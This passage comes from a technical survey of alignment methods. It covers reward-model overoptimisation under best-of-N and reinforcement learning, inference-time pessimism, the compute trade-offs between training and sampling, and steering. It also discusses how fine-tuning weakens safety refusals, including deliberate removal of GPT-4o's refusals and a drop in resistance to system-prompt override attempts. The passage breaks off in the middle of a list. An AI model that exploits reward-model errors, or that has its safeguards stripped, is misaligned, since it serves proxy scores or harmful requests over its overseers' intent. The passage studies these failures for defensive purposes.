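Overoptimisation occurs when the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by replacing human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each one, by either best-of-N or reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

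best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. A larger b means errors do more damage as optimisation continues. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

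They distinguish several causes. If the reward model's errors are only normally distributed noise, as in the example with two reward models, true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. This matters for hybrids because fine-tuning changes the model's responses, and a reward model trained on the old ones may score the new ones inaccurately.

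Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a developer can't add up the divergence from the two steps and use either method's curve to predict the result. A KL penalty did not help much either. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

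They also estimated the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons and training a new reward model between rounds of reinforcement learning. Dividing the same total distance d into k rounds would raise the final gold score by b × d × log k, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round. This estimate is calculated rather than measured, but it supports training a new reward model on the tuned model's responses before using one to search those responses.

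*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimisation in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. A DPO model may therefore be past its peak win rate before any search begins.

### How much the preference data can support

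More preference data makes a reward model safer to optimise against, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

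K is the KL divergence from a starting model that has learned nothing from the comparisons, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.01, the data term is about 8.7, so the limit stops rising once K reaches 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 12%.

The proof does not restrict how a method uses the comparisons, so the limit also applies to a hybrid that trains on them and then searches with a reward model trained on the same comparisons. But the proof assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model can generalise to some of those responses.

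To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, trained on noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score from best-of-N. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The larger reward models gave better support for the square root.

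### Coverage and the best number of samples

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close any inference-time method can get to a good comparison policy when its reward model is imperfect. Their answer depends on two quantities. ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the model being sampled. C measures coverage as

C = average of (comparison policy's probability ÷ sampled model's probability)

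with the average taken over responses from the comparison policy. Suppose that 10% of the model's responses are good and the comparison policy returns only those, in the same proportions. Then C is 10. If only 1% are good, C is 100, so a *lower* C means better coverage.

In the worst case, every method falls short of the comparison policy by at least ¼ × ε × √C in true reward. More samples can't remove this minimum shortfall, because nothing in the scores distinguishes mistaken high scores from correct ones.

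For best-of-N, the shortfall has an upper bound that behaves roughly like

C/N + ε × √N

when rewards range from 0 to 1. (This leaves out constants and a logarithmic factor.) The coverage term, C/N, shrinks because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The error term, ε × √N, grows because more samples are also more likely to include a rare response that the reward model badly overrates. If one response in a thousand is of this kind, four samples will almost never include one, but a thousand samples will do so 63% of the time.

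With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.39 at N = 30, 0.20 at N = 100 and 0.33 at N = 1,000. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the shortfall does grow with √N, so the increase doesn't just come from a loose proof. Even with the best N, the guarantee is only on the order of the cube root of C × ε², while the theoretical limit is on the order of its square root. For C × ε² = 0.001, those roots are 0.1 and 0.03. Best-of-N can match the limit if the comparison policy never makes any response much more likely than the sampled model does, which is a stricter condition than a low average ratio.

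### Inference-time pessimism

The method that Huang and colleagues propose, inference-time pessimism, limits how much a high score can raise a response's probability. It gives each response the weight

weight = max(0, (score − λ) ÷ γ)

A weight of 3 makes a response three times as likely as before. The developer chooses γ, and a higher value keeps the output closer to the original model. The algorithm goes as follows:

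1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ that makes their average weight equal to 1.
3. Calculate the largest weight possible, which is the weight of a response with the maximum score.
4. Go through a new batch of N responses one at a time. Accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and return the first one accepted.
5. If the algorithm rejects all of them, return one further random response.

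Suppose four responses score 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the maximum score is 1, and γ is 0.2. The cut-off is then 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The algorithm never accepts the two lowest-scoring responses, accepts the one scoring 0.6 a third of the time, and always accepts the one scoring 1. If the new batch contains the same four scores in random order, the algorithm returns the top response five times out of six, whereas best-of-4 would always return it.

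Under pessimism, the weight rises linearly with the score, while under the RLHF target it rises exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and 1, pessimism with γ = 0.1 can make a response at most 11 times as likely, while the RLHF target with β = 0.1 can make it up to about 22,000 times as likely. A rare response with a mistakenly high score therefore gains much less under pessimism.

With the best γ, the method's shortfall is on the order of ε × √C, which matches the theoretical limit apart from a constant. For a fixed γ, adding samples beyond the required number never makes this guarantee worse. But the best γ depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

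Huang and colleagues tested the method on maths and multiple-choice questions, using four reward models ranging from OASST (1.4 billion parameters) to ARMO-RM (8 billion). The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over single samples from Mistral-7B. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples.

| Task | OASST, pessimism | OASST, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
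| GSM8K | 4.2 | −12.1 | 53.2 | 63.7 |
| MMLU, maths and chemistry | 1.3 | −1.7 | 24.6 | 22.2 |
| MATH | 10.3 | −20.1 | 91.4 | 102.1 |

With OASST, selecting among thousands of samples made the model worse on every task than not selecting, and pessimism prevented this. With ARMO-RM, pessimism reduced the gain on GSM8K, and the MMLU differences are well within the noise. The comparison favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues selected the best γ but fixed N at 8,192. They report that the two methods perform similarly when N is also well chosen. They attribute this to the benchmarks, where answers are either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that best-of-N with a suitable N is nearly optimal in that case.

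### Judging best-of-N by win rate

Block, who co-wrote that paper, later reached a more favourable view of best-of-N by changing the measure of success. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) use the win rate against an ordinary sample from the same model, judged by true quality instead of the reward model's score. They measure error in a similar way, as the chance that the reward model ranks two ordinary samples wrongly, with half an error if only one of the true and estimated rewards is tied. They argue that this suits preference data better than squared error, because labellers provide comparisons rather than numbers, and because doubling every score would change the squared error but not the response that best-of-N selects.

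They also measure coverage differently, as the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds M times the sampled model's. If the comparison policy gives a response a probability of 0.5 and the sampled model gives it 0.01, the excess is 0.4 for M = 10 and zero for M = 50.

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that best-of-N falls short of the comparison policy's win rate by at most

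N × ranking error + excess at M = N

The ranking error grows in proportion to N because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely, including those the reward model ranks wrongly. Provably, no other method working from samples and scores can improve on the worst-case guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor. Best-of-N with a suitable N is therefore close to optimal for win rate, although too large an N still causes overoptimisation.

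The two papers don't contradict each other, because one measures average reward and the other measures win rate. The worst cases for average reward involve rare responses whose true reward is very different from their score. Such responses hardly affect the win rate, which counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one equally. Sriraman and Block prove that a small ranking error doesn't guarantee a small loss of average reward. The win rate may be the better measure for everyday helpfulness, but the size of the loss matters for rare and severe harms.

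Their alternative to best-of-N is to draw N samples and return a random one from the top N/M, rounded up. With M = 16 and N = 16, this is ordinary best-of-16. With N = 1,600, it picks at random from the top 100. This approximates a policy that makes no response more than M times as likely as it is under the model being sampled, so the worst-case damage from ranking errors depends on M rather than N. Once N is well above M, more samples mainly make the cut-off more precise, so they add computation with little benefit.

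Sriraman and Block also construct cases where inference-time pessimism does much worse on win rate than their variant. But they ran no experiments, and a developer still has to choose M. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when performance doesn't have to hold up as N grows.

### How training changes the search

These results apply to a hybrid if the sampled model is the tuned one. Training usually improves coverage by making good responses more common, which lowers C. It also makes overrated responses more common, which raises ε even if the reward model hasn't changed, because ε is an average over the responses the model generates. The guarantees from Huang and colleagues depend on C × ε². If training halves C but raises ε by more than 41%, the guarantee for the search gets worse.

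Suppose, for example, that 89% of a model's responses are ordinary, with a true reward and score of 0, and 10% are good, with a true reward and score of 1. The remaining 1% are flawed, with a true reward of 0 but a score of 1.2. Training with β = 0.5 raises the share of good responses to 42% and of flawed ones to 6%. The table shows how often best-of-N returns each kind when it uses the same reward model.

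| Samples, N | Untuned: good (%) | Untuned: flawed (%) | Tuned: good (%) | Tuned: flawed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 42 | 6 |
| 4 | 33 | 4 | 70 | 23 |
| 23 | 73 | 21 | 22 | 78 |
| 100 | 37 | 63 | 0.1 | 99.9 |

The untuned model does best with 23 samples, while the tuned model does almost as well with only four, so training makes most of the sampling unnecessary. But a developer who kept N at 23 after training would get a good response only 22% of the time, far less often than without training. The average score would rise throughout, so the developer couldn't detect the problem from the reward model's scores. C falls from 10 to 2.4, but the mean squared error rises from 0.014 to 0.091, so their product rises from 0.14 to 0.21, consistent with the tuned model's slightly lower peak.

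Changing the selection rule helps. If the developer draws many samples from the tuned model and returns a random one from the top half, as in Sriraman and Block's method with M = 2, the result is good about 85% of the time. A better reward model helps even more, with fewer samples. If the reward model scores flawed responses 0 and good ones 1, best-of-4 on the tuned model returns a good response 89% of the time.

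Cautious sampling can't remove errors that training has already made common, because it limits only how far the output moves from the *tuned* model. The plausibility filter in alignment-aware decoding has the same weakness, since it relies on the DPO model's own probabilities. The calibration in *InfAlign* doesn't help with misranked responses either, because it preserves the order of the scores. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning typically makes responses less varied, so training can also worsen coverage.

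The developer should therefore choose N again after each training run, using human raters or a separate judge. The best N may be much smaller than before, possibly 1.

None of these studies varies the strength of training and the number of samples together while measuring true quality. Aouad and colleagues test best-of-N and exponential tilting separately, both starting from one fixed model, and leave policy training to future work. Gao and colleagues had a gold reward model and checkpoints from many stages of reinforcement learning, but ran best-of-N only from the initial model. Running best-of-N from those checkpoints with different values of N would have tested the combination directly.

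The closest evidence is Berdoz and colleagues' comparison of light and full DPO training, which tested best-of-N only at N = 2. On UltraFeedback, best-of-2 improved on greedy decoding by about the same amount after either kind of training. On HH-RLHF, best-of-2 scored higher than greedy decoding after light training but slightly lower after full training. The lower score could result from overoptimisation or from comparing random samples with greedy decoding.

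## What each division costs in training and in use

Reward errors make it unwise to draw too many samples from a tuned model, and the available computing power also limits the number. The developer pays for training once but for sampling with every query, so the cheapest division between them depends on how many queries the model receives and how long the objective stays the same.

### What the developer pays for once

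Pan and colleagues list savings on training, labelled data and storage among the attractions of training-free methods. A method that relies on a trained helper model gives up some of these savings, but the helper can take far less compute to train than the served model. To tune Llama 2 on trivia and arithmetic, Liu and colleagues needed four A100 GPUs for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, but a 256-chip TPU system for the 70-billion-parameter model. Proxy-tuning avoids having to tune the largest model. Hu and colleagues trained each of their value models in a few hours on a single H200 GPU. They used the same value model to steer the untuned and tuned versions of a served model, so they didn't have to train a separate one for each version.

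Storage needs vary by method. At two bytes per parameter, a fully tuned copy of an 8B model takes 16 gigabytes, an adapter with 40 million parameters takes 80 megabytes, and a steering vector of 4,096 numbers takes 8 kilobytes. Disk space is cheap, so the difference in size matters mainly when a developer serves many variants at once. Each fully tuned copy needs its own GPU memory, while customers with different prompts or steering vectors can share one copy of the model.

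### When distilling best-of-16 pays off

The figures in this example are illustrative arithmetic, not measurements. A model needs about two operations per parameter to read or write a token. Training on a token takes about six, because the algorithm also has to work backwards through the model to compute the updates. For an 8B model, an 8B reward model and responses of 500 tokens, the costs are:

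- writing one response: 8 × 10¹² operations
- scoring one response: 8 × 10¹²
- answering a query with best-of-16: 2.6 × 10¹⁴, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ more than writing a single response
- training on one selected response: 2.4 × 10¹³

Suppose the developer runs best-of-16 on 60,000 training prompts and fine-tunes the model once on the winners. This takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, over nine tenths of them for sampling and scoring. If single responses from the tuned model are then as good as the original model's best-of-16 responses, generating one response per query instead of 16 saves as much computation as the training used after about 68,000 queries.

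When the two models are the same size, the general formula is

break-even queries = training prompts × (2N + 3) ÷ (2N − 1)

| Samples, N | Break-even with 60,000 training prompts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 140,000 |
| 4 | 94,000 |
| 16 | 68,000 |
| 64 | 62,000 |

A training prompt takes only slightly more compute than a query answered with best-of-N, so for large N, the break-even number of queries is close to the number of training prompts. Scaling both models equally doesn't change this number. With two 70B models, training takes 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, but each query saves proportionally more. Shrinking only the reward model, to 1B, reduces the compute for best-of-16 and moves the break-even point to 74,000 queries.

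The condition that quality must match matters more. In Gui and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses barely improved the model. Their full BoNBoN loss also trains on the worst response and needs the reference model's probabilities for both, which raises the break-even point from 68,000 to 77,000 queries. For N = 8, the break-even point would be 96,000. But their trained model reached a win rate of about 85%, roughly what best-of-6 achieves in theory. Compared with best-of-6, the same training would break even only after about 131,000 queries.

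The choice between training and best-of-16 can depend on how often the objective changes. At 1,000 queries a day, the training in the original example takes 68 days to save as much computation as it used, so a developer who revises the reward model every month should keep using best-of-16. At 100,000 queries a day, it takes about 16 hours. A service with a million queries a year could retrain up to 14 times in that year and still save computation.

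If only the reward model changes, a developer can rescore stored responses from the original model instead of sampling new ones, which lowers the break-even point to about 37,000 queries. This works for methods such as BoNBoN, which train on a fixed set of responses, but not for J-BOND, which needs fresh samples because the model it imitates keeps changing.

The number of operations is only a rough guide to monetary cost. The developer can generate training samples in large batches when hardware is idle, while users expect quick answers, so an operation during training may cost less than one during use. But the example leaves out staff time, testing and failed runs. Four additional training runs on the same samples to find good settings would raise the break-even point to 91,000.

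### What the methods add to each response

The next table compares each division's computation per generated token with that of the served model alone. These figures also come from arithmetic, assuming two bytes per parameter and helpers as large as the served model unless the table gives a size.

| Scheme | Computation | Additional memory |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | about 1 | negligible |
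| Cached prompt of 1,011 tokens, 8B model | 1.03 | 0.13 GB, shared between queries |
| 70B model guided by two 7B models | 1.2 | 28 GB |
| 13B model guided by two 7B models | 2.1 | 28 GB |
| Tuned and untuned versions of one model | 2 | a second copy, or an adapter |
| Value model steering 20% of tokens | 3 to 4 | a second model |
| Value model steering every token | 11 | a second model |
| Best-of-8 | 16 | a second model |

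Proxy-tuning was slower than expected from the operation counts. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the tuned 70B model took 55.7 seconds to generate a 512-token response, and the guided one took 88.2 seconds. Across three combinations of prompt and response length, guidance multiplied the running time by 1.42 to 1.63 at 70B and by 2.32 to 2.54 at 13B. Much of the delay came from running the three models one after another for each token. A trial version that ran them in parallel took about as long as the tuned model alone, but used three GPUs instead of one.

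Guiding a large model still takes little compute compared with sampling it repeatedly, so direct tuning needs many more queries to become worthwhile. Suppose the developer has 60,000 responses of 500 tokens for training. Tuning a 70B model on them takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ more operations than tuning a 7B model, and guidance by two 7B models adds 1.4 × 10¹³ operations to each response. Direct tuning then becomes worthwhile after about 810,000 queries, twelve times as many as for best-of-16. Accounting for the measured slowdowns and the better quality of the directly tuned model would lower this number.

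The case for guidance is weaker at 13B. The guided model needs nearly four times as much computation as the 7B chat model alone, but scored only 0.9 points higher on open instructions and 3.4 points higher on arithmetic.

Realignment and alignment-aware decoding run two versions of the same model, which doubles the computation. If the tuned version is an adapter, the two can share most of their weights in memory. Best-of-2 also generates two tokens for every one the user sees, and then scores the responses, so alignment-aware decoding's advantage over it didn't come from using more computation. SDA, which amplifies an instruction, takes one pass per token for its first answer and two for the final one. This is about three times the usual computation, plus a call to GPT-4.1.

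### Long prompts and caching

Without caching, processing URIAL's 1,011-token prompt takes an 8B model about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations per query, twice as many as generating a 500-token response. Serving software can avoid most of this computation by processing the prompt once, storing the intermediate results, and reusing them for every query that begins with the same text. The model still has to use the stored results when it processes each new token, which adds about 3% to the computation per token for a model built like Llama 3 8B.

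Very long prompts require substantial computation and memory even with caching. Processing a 16,384-token prompt, the longest that Ye and colleagues allowed, from scratch on the same 8B model would take as much computation as best-of-16. Caching it would take about 2.1 gigabytes, and attending to the cached prompt would increase the computation for each new token by more than half.

Caching also changes how soon context distillation saves computation. Suppose distilling URIAL's prompt takes 10,000 responses of 500 tokens, and each response takes a total of 4 × 10¹³ operations for the student to generate it, the teacher to process it and the student to be trained on it. Distillation makes up for this computation after about 24,000 queries if the model would otherwise process the prompt every time, but only after about 1.5 million if the prompt is cached. Saving computation is therefore a poor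 reason to distil a short, stable prompt. It is a better reason for long prompts, and for retrieval methods that choose different examples for each query, since caching helps only when the text is identical. A cached prompt also still takes up space in the context window, and Liu and colleagues note that long prompts leave less room for the response.

### Steering only some of the tokens

Much of the computation in guided decoding doesn't change the output. In the instruction-following experiments of Liu and colleagues, guidance changed the base model's first choice at only 13.5% to 24.6% of positions, depending on the benchmark. These changes were most common early in the response, but guiding only the first few tokens had limited success because the base model tended to revert to endless repetition.

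Hu and colleagues' sparse steering avoids some of this work by steering only about 20% of tokens. Scoring ten candidates at every position would take ten value-model passes per token, while sparse steering takes two on average. In most settings, it matched the quality of best-of-8. Hu and colleagues estimate that it takes about twice the compute of ordinary decoding, compared with eight times for best-of-8.

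Their estimate leaves out some of the compute on both sides of the comparison. The served model needs one pass for each token, and the value model also has to read the tokens it did not help choose, which brings the total to between three and four passes per token. But best-of-8 needs eight passes for scoring as well as eight for writing, so it still takes about four times as much compute. A smaller value model reduces the compute for steering further. With a 4B value model and a 14B served model, steering 20% of tokens would take less than twice as much compute as ordinary decoding.

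Hu and colleagues also combined sparse steering with best-of-N and compared it with plain best-of-N at the same quality, on an H200 GPU:

| Untuned model | Sampling time, plain (s) | Sampling time, steered (s) | Memory, plain (GB) | Memory, steered (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.5 | 10.7 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.4 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 19.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.5 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 14.6 |

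Steering made sampling 5.5 to 18.9 times faster and roughly doubled memory use. The largest gain was for Llama, whose untuned version rarely writes a well-organised answer. Plain best-of-N probably needs many samples to find one, so the gain should be smaller on a tuned model. The test processed one request at a time, whereas a busy service would process many together.

### Steering vectors

Adding a vector to a model's activations takes a few thousand additions per layer, which is negligible next to the billions of operations needed for each token. Choosing a suitable vector for each query takes more work. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, do so in two steps:

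1. Decide whether to steer. The method finds the main directions in which activations vary among queries that need steering, such as jailbreaks. It then measures how much of the new query's activation, after subtracting the average for those queries, lies along these directions. If the remainder is (3, 4) and only the first direction counts, the share is 9/25, or 0.36. A higher share leads to stronger steering.
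2. Build the vector. The method blends several prototype vectors, each representing a common difference between good and bad responses, and a small network adds a correction for the query.

The table compares their method with three others. Training times are for Llama 3 8B. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic problems for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 87% before the developers added steering against jailbreaks.

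| Method | Training time (s) | Time per token (ms) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer | 70 | 40.38 | 91 |
| FineSteer | 113 | 40.43 | 89 |
| TruthFlow | 156 | 40.49 | 74 |
| BiPO | 8,951 | not reported | 16 |

Building a vector for each query adds almost nothing to the running time compared with AlphaSteer, which applies a fixed vector. Weng and colleagues did not time the model without steering, so their figures don't show how much time steering itself adds, though the arithmetic suggests very little.

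The accuracy column shows that steering every query, including harmless ones, as BiPO and TruthFlow do, lowers the model's accuracy on arithmetic. When Weng and colleagues removed the first step from their method, FineSteer, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95% to 34%. That step needs examples of ordinary queries, but not many. With 2,000 examples, instead of the 12,000 that AlphaSteer normally uses, Qwen scored 94% with FineSteer and 55% with AlphaSteer. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear whether such small training sets are enough for much larger ones.

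### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer expects a million queries and has 10²⁰ operations to divide between training and use, with the same two 8B models as before. Without training, this is enough for best-of-6 on every query, with a win rate of at most 86% by the reward model's scores. Distilling best-of-16 first and then returning single responses would use about a quarter of the operations, and the win rate would be 94% if distillation were perfect.

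Using the rest of the budget to sample from the tuned model would allow best-of-5, equivalent in theory to best-of-80 on the original model. By this calculation, combining fine-tuning with best-of-n sampling looks better than either alone. However, the calculation assumes the reward model's scores are accurate, and stronger selection makes its errors more common. The best division may therefore leave part of the budget unused, or use it to improve the reward model.

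Research on training for best-of-N deals with only part of this problem. Ousherovitch and Tewari tested compute aligned training on maths answers that a program can check, and Li and colleagues tested tail extrapolation on preference rewards. Both methods assume that the developer has already decided how many samples to draw in use. To choose that number and the amount of training together, the developer also needs an estimate of traffic and a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's errors.

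### The lack of a common measure

Pan and colleagues say the field has no unified way to measure overhead, and call for one that covers memory, processor use and time. They don't report overhead in their own comparison of four defences, so a reader can't tell how much RA-LLM's repeated checks of each request add compared with steering.

A method's measured efficiency can depend on whether a paper reports computation, model passes or running time. Guiding a 70B model with two 7B models adds 20% to the computation. It adds about 50% to the running time when the models run one after another, and almost nothing when they run in parallel on more GPUs. In the best-of-N comparison by Hu and colleagues, steering reduced the number of model passes by a factor of 3 to 6 but the sampling time by a factor of up to 18.9. Comparing one paper's count of passes with another's running times could therefore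 rank the same methods in either order.

Total running time also doesn't show how long a user waits for the first word. Proxy-tuning and steering vectors let a service display each token as the model writes it. Best-of-N has to finish and score every response before displaying any, even with enough GPUs to write them all at once. This delay may matter more than the computing bill for a chat assistant, but it hardly matters for overnight document processing.

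## Which behaviour to train in and which to leave adjustable

Retraining is most expensive for behaviour that keeps changing, so a developer can also choose between fine-tuning and training-free methods by how much each behaviour needs to vary. A model should always refuse to help build a chemical weapon, whoever and wherever the user is, but rules about alcohol in fiction may need to differ between users. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, give the example of a publisher in the Arab and Islamic regions that wants no alcoholic drinks in its stories, a rule that few publishers elsewhere would accept.

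The natural division is to train in the refusals that must always hold and set local rules at inference time. A trained refusal is part of the weights, so nobody who deploys the model has to remember to add it. A rule in a prompt is easy to change and can differ between customers. Zhang and colleagues argue that realigning the model for each group of users would be prohibitively expensive.

Both trained and training-free safeguards can fail. Later fine-tuning can weaken trained refusals, even unintentionally. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are free to download) can effortlessly leave out the system prompt, filter or guide model. Trained safeguards are less likely to be lost through carelessness, but neither kind stops someone who has the weights and wants to remove the safeguard.

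### How later fine-tuning weakens safety

Removing a model's safety behaviour on purpose is easy. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed model, to refuse less. Fine-tuning raised the share of its answers that were helpful but broke the safety rules in the prompt from 0.8% to 24.1%. Its score on MT-Bench hardly changed, falling from 9.03 to 8.98.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safety by accident. Training data for a specialist task consists almost entirely of requests the model should answer, so nothing in the loss preserves refusals as the weights change. Refusals also depend heavily on the first few tokens, so a small change there can undo them. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) cite work by Qi and colleagues for the claim that 100 harmless examples can substantially reduce refusals. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, describe the same work more cautiously,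 saying that a few adversarial examples can compromise safety and that ordinary instruction datasets can degrade it.

Measurements before and after fine-tuning show uneven damage. Chawla and colleagues trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conversations about wealth management, then had a judge model assess responses to harmful requests.

| Test | Harmless responses before (%) | After (%) |
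|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, standard | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| HarmBench, contextual | 98.4 | 90.3 |
| Sorry-Bench | 83.6 | 75.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 62.2 | 81.4 |

The contextual test has only 62 prompts, so the drop on it amounts to five responses. The paper's text reports a drop of 3.6 points on the standard HarmBench test, but its tables show no drop. On WildJailbreak, where the requests are disguised, the specialised model did much better than the original. The paper doesn't explain why.

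OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) makes a similar comparison for gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models fine-tuned from OpenAI's gpt-oss models to classify content. OpenAI doesn't intend them for chat, but tested them as chatbots because anyone who downloads them can use them that way. In the 20-billion-parameter version, the rate of safe responses to requests about violent crime fell from 74.4% to 65.7%, and resistance to user messages that try to override the system prompt fell from 63.9% to 51.2%. On sexual content involving minors, the rate of safe responses rose from 86.6% to 96.7%. OpenAI calls the losses on disallowed content minor, but they show that even fine-tuning for a safety-related task can weaken other trained behaviour.

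### Borrowing safety from a small model

One response is to let fine-tuning supply the skill and add safety at inference time. AlignBeam, the method of Chawla and colleagues, borrows safety from a small chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and leaves both models' weights unchanged. For each request, it works as follows:

1. Both models read the request and the text so far. The method takes the safe model's 50 likeliest tokens, converts each to text, and looks that text up in the specialised model's vocabulary. It drops any token that the specialised model would split into pieces, about 12% of them when the models come from different families.
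2. Each remaining token gets a score of α × safe model's probability + (1 − α) × specialised model's probability, with α = 0.5. The method rescales the scores to sum to one.
3. The three highest-scoring tokens each start a separate response, called a beam. The method extends each beam with the top-scoring token until it has 6 tokens, or 20 for a maths model.
4. The specialised model finishes each beam alone. A judge then rates how harmful each response is, and the method returns the safest.

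Suppose the specialised model would begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" (probability 0.7) rather than "I" (0.1), while the safe model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.05 and 0.8. The mixed scores are 0.375 for "Sure" and 0.45 for "I". The top beam therefore starts with "I", as a refusal would, and the specialised model usually continues the refusal. The maths model was an exception. With six mixed tokens, it began to refuse but then answered the harmful request, so it needed 20 mixed tokens.

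The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused without and with AlignBeam, and accuracy on the model's own task.

| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench, standard | WildJailbreak | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama-3-8B (medicine) | 40.2 → 91.7 | 16.8 → 78.4 | 14.1 → 16.2 | 13.1 → 12.7 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6 → 94.8 | 23.4 → 79.6 | 42.7 → 33.2 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2 → 80.6 | 12.6 → 63.5 | 11.5 → 15.0 | 77.0 → 76.6 |
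| Llama-3.1-8B (untuned) | 17.5 → 94.4 | 15.0 → 79.6 | 13.3 → 19.7 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B (untuned) | 91.9 → 95.8 | 61.7 → 80.8 | 16.1 → 20.9 | not reported |

The gains on openly harmful requests are large, though smaller than the refusal rates suggest. Across AdvBench and HarmBench, the average refusal rate rose from 35.1% to 87.8%, while the share of responses that a judge model considered harmless rose from 63.6% to 95.3%. The unguided models often wrote incoherent text, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Chawla and colleagues call the gain in refusals a lower bound on the gain in safety, but the share of responses judged harmless rose by less than the refusal rate did.

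AlignBeam did little against WildJailbreak's disguised requests, where harm can emerge after the mixed tokens end. The paper attributes the finance model's drop in refusals to different wording and says the content became safer, but its table shows harmless responses falling from 43.2% to 41.4%. AlignBeam also reduced harmless responses on this test from models that already had safety training, from 62.2% to 52.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 81.4% to 62.9% for the wealth-management version. A 3-billion-parameter guide may lower a better-trained model's safety towards its own level.

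A much simpler method did almost as well as AlignBeam. When Chawla and colleagues forced the untuned Llama model to begin every response with a refusal, it refused 97.7% of AdvBench requests and 82.0% of HarmBench ones. It also refused 23.7% of the harmless but alarming-looking requests in OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 22.3% under AlignBeam and 11.0% with no defence. So beyond supplying a cautious opening, AlignBeam's safe model did little to help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. AlignBeam took about five times as long as ordinary decoding, while forcing the opening took about two to three times as long.

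The evidence on utility is thin. It covers two of the five models and comes from a lighter setting with one beam, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the safe model. Nobody has measured how the full safety setting affects a specialist model's performance. The medical model started at 13.1% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score at least 20%, so the test could hardly have detected a loss of skill.

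These five models also don't show that AlignBeam *restores* lost safety, because the paper doesn't report how they behaved before they were specialised. It describes the maths model as never having learned to refuse, and the untuned Llama model refused fewer requests than the medical and finance models. The wealth-management adapter is a better test. AlignBeam raised its share of harmless responses on Sorry-Bench from 75.7% to 85.0%, slightly above the original model's 83.6%.

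### Steering across model families

Gan and colleagues argue that mixing token probabilities works poorly for specialised models because the guide lacks their specialist knowledge. The guide can even keep the model writing when it would otherwise have stopped. Mathstral-7B, a maths model, solved 79.0% of GSM8K problems on its own. When the researchers mixed in a guide's probabilities throughout the response, it solved about 76% with each of three guides but only 27.7% with a fourth, Qwen3-8B. In 84.8% of the wrong answers with Qwen3-8B, the response contained the right number, but the model kept writing and the scoring program took a later number. AlignBeam should avoid most of this because it applies mixing only to the opening of the response.

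Their own method, CREST, changes the specialised model's internal activations instead. Ordinary steering takes its direction from the model it steers, which is risky if fine-tuning has damaged that model's sense of what is safe. CREST takes the direction from a healthy model of any family. During setup, both models process the same 100 prompts, half safe and half unsafe, and the method fits a matrix W that converts the guide's activations into the specialised model's. Then, for each request:

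1. The specialised model writes up to 15 tokens unaided.
2. The method compares its activations at that point with the average difference between its safe and unsafe responses, found during setup. If the response looks safe, the model continues without steering.
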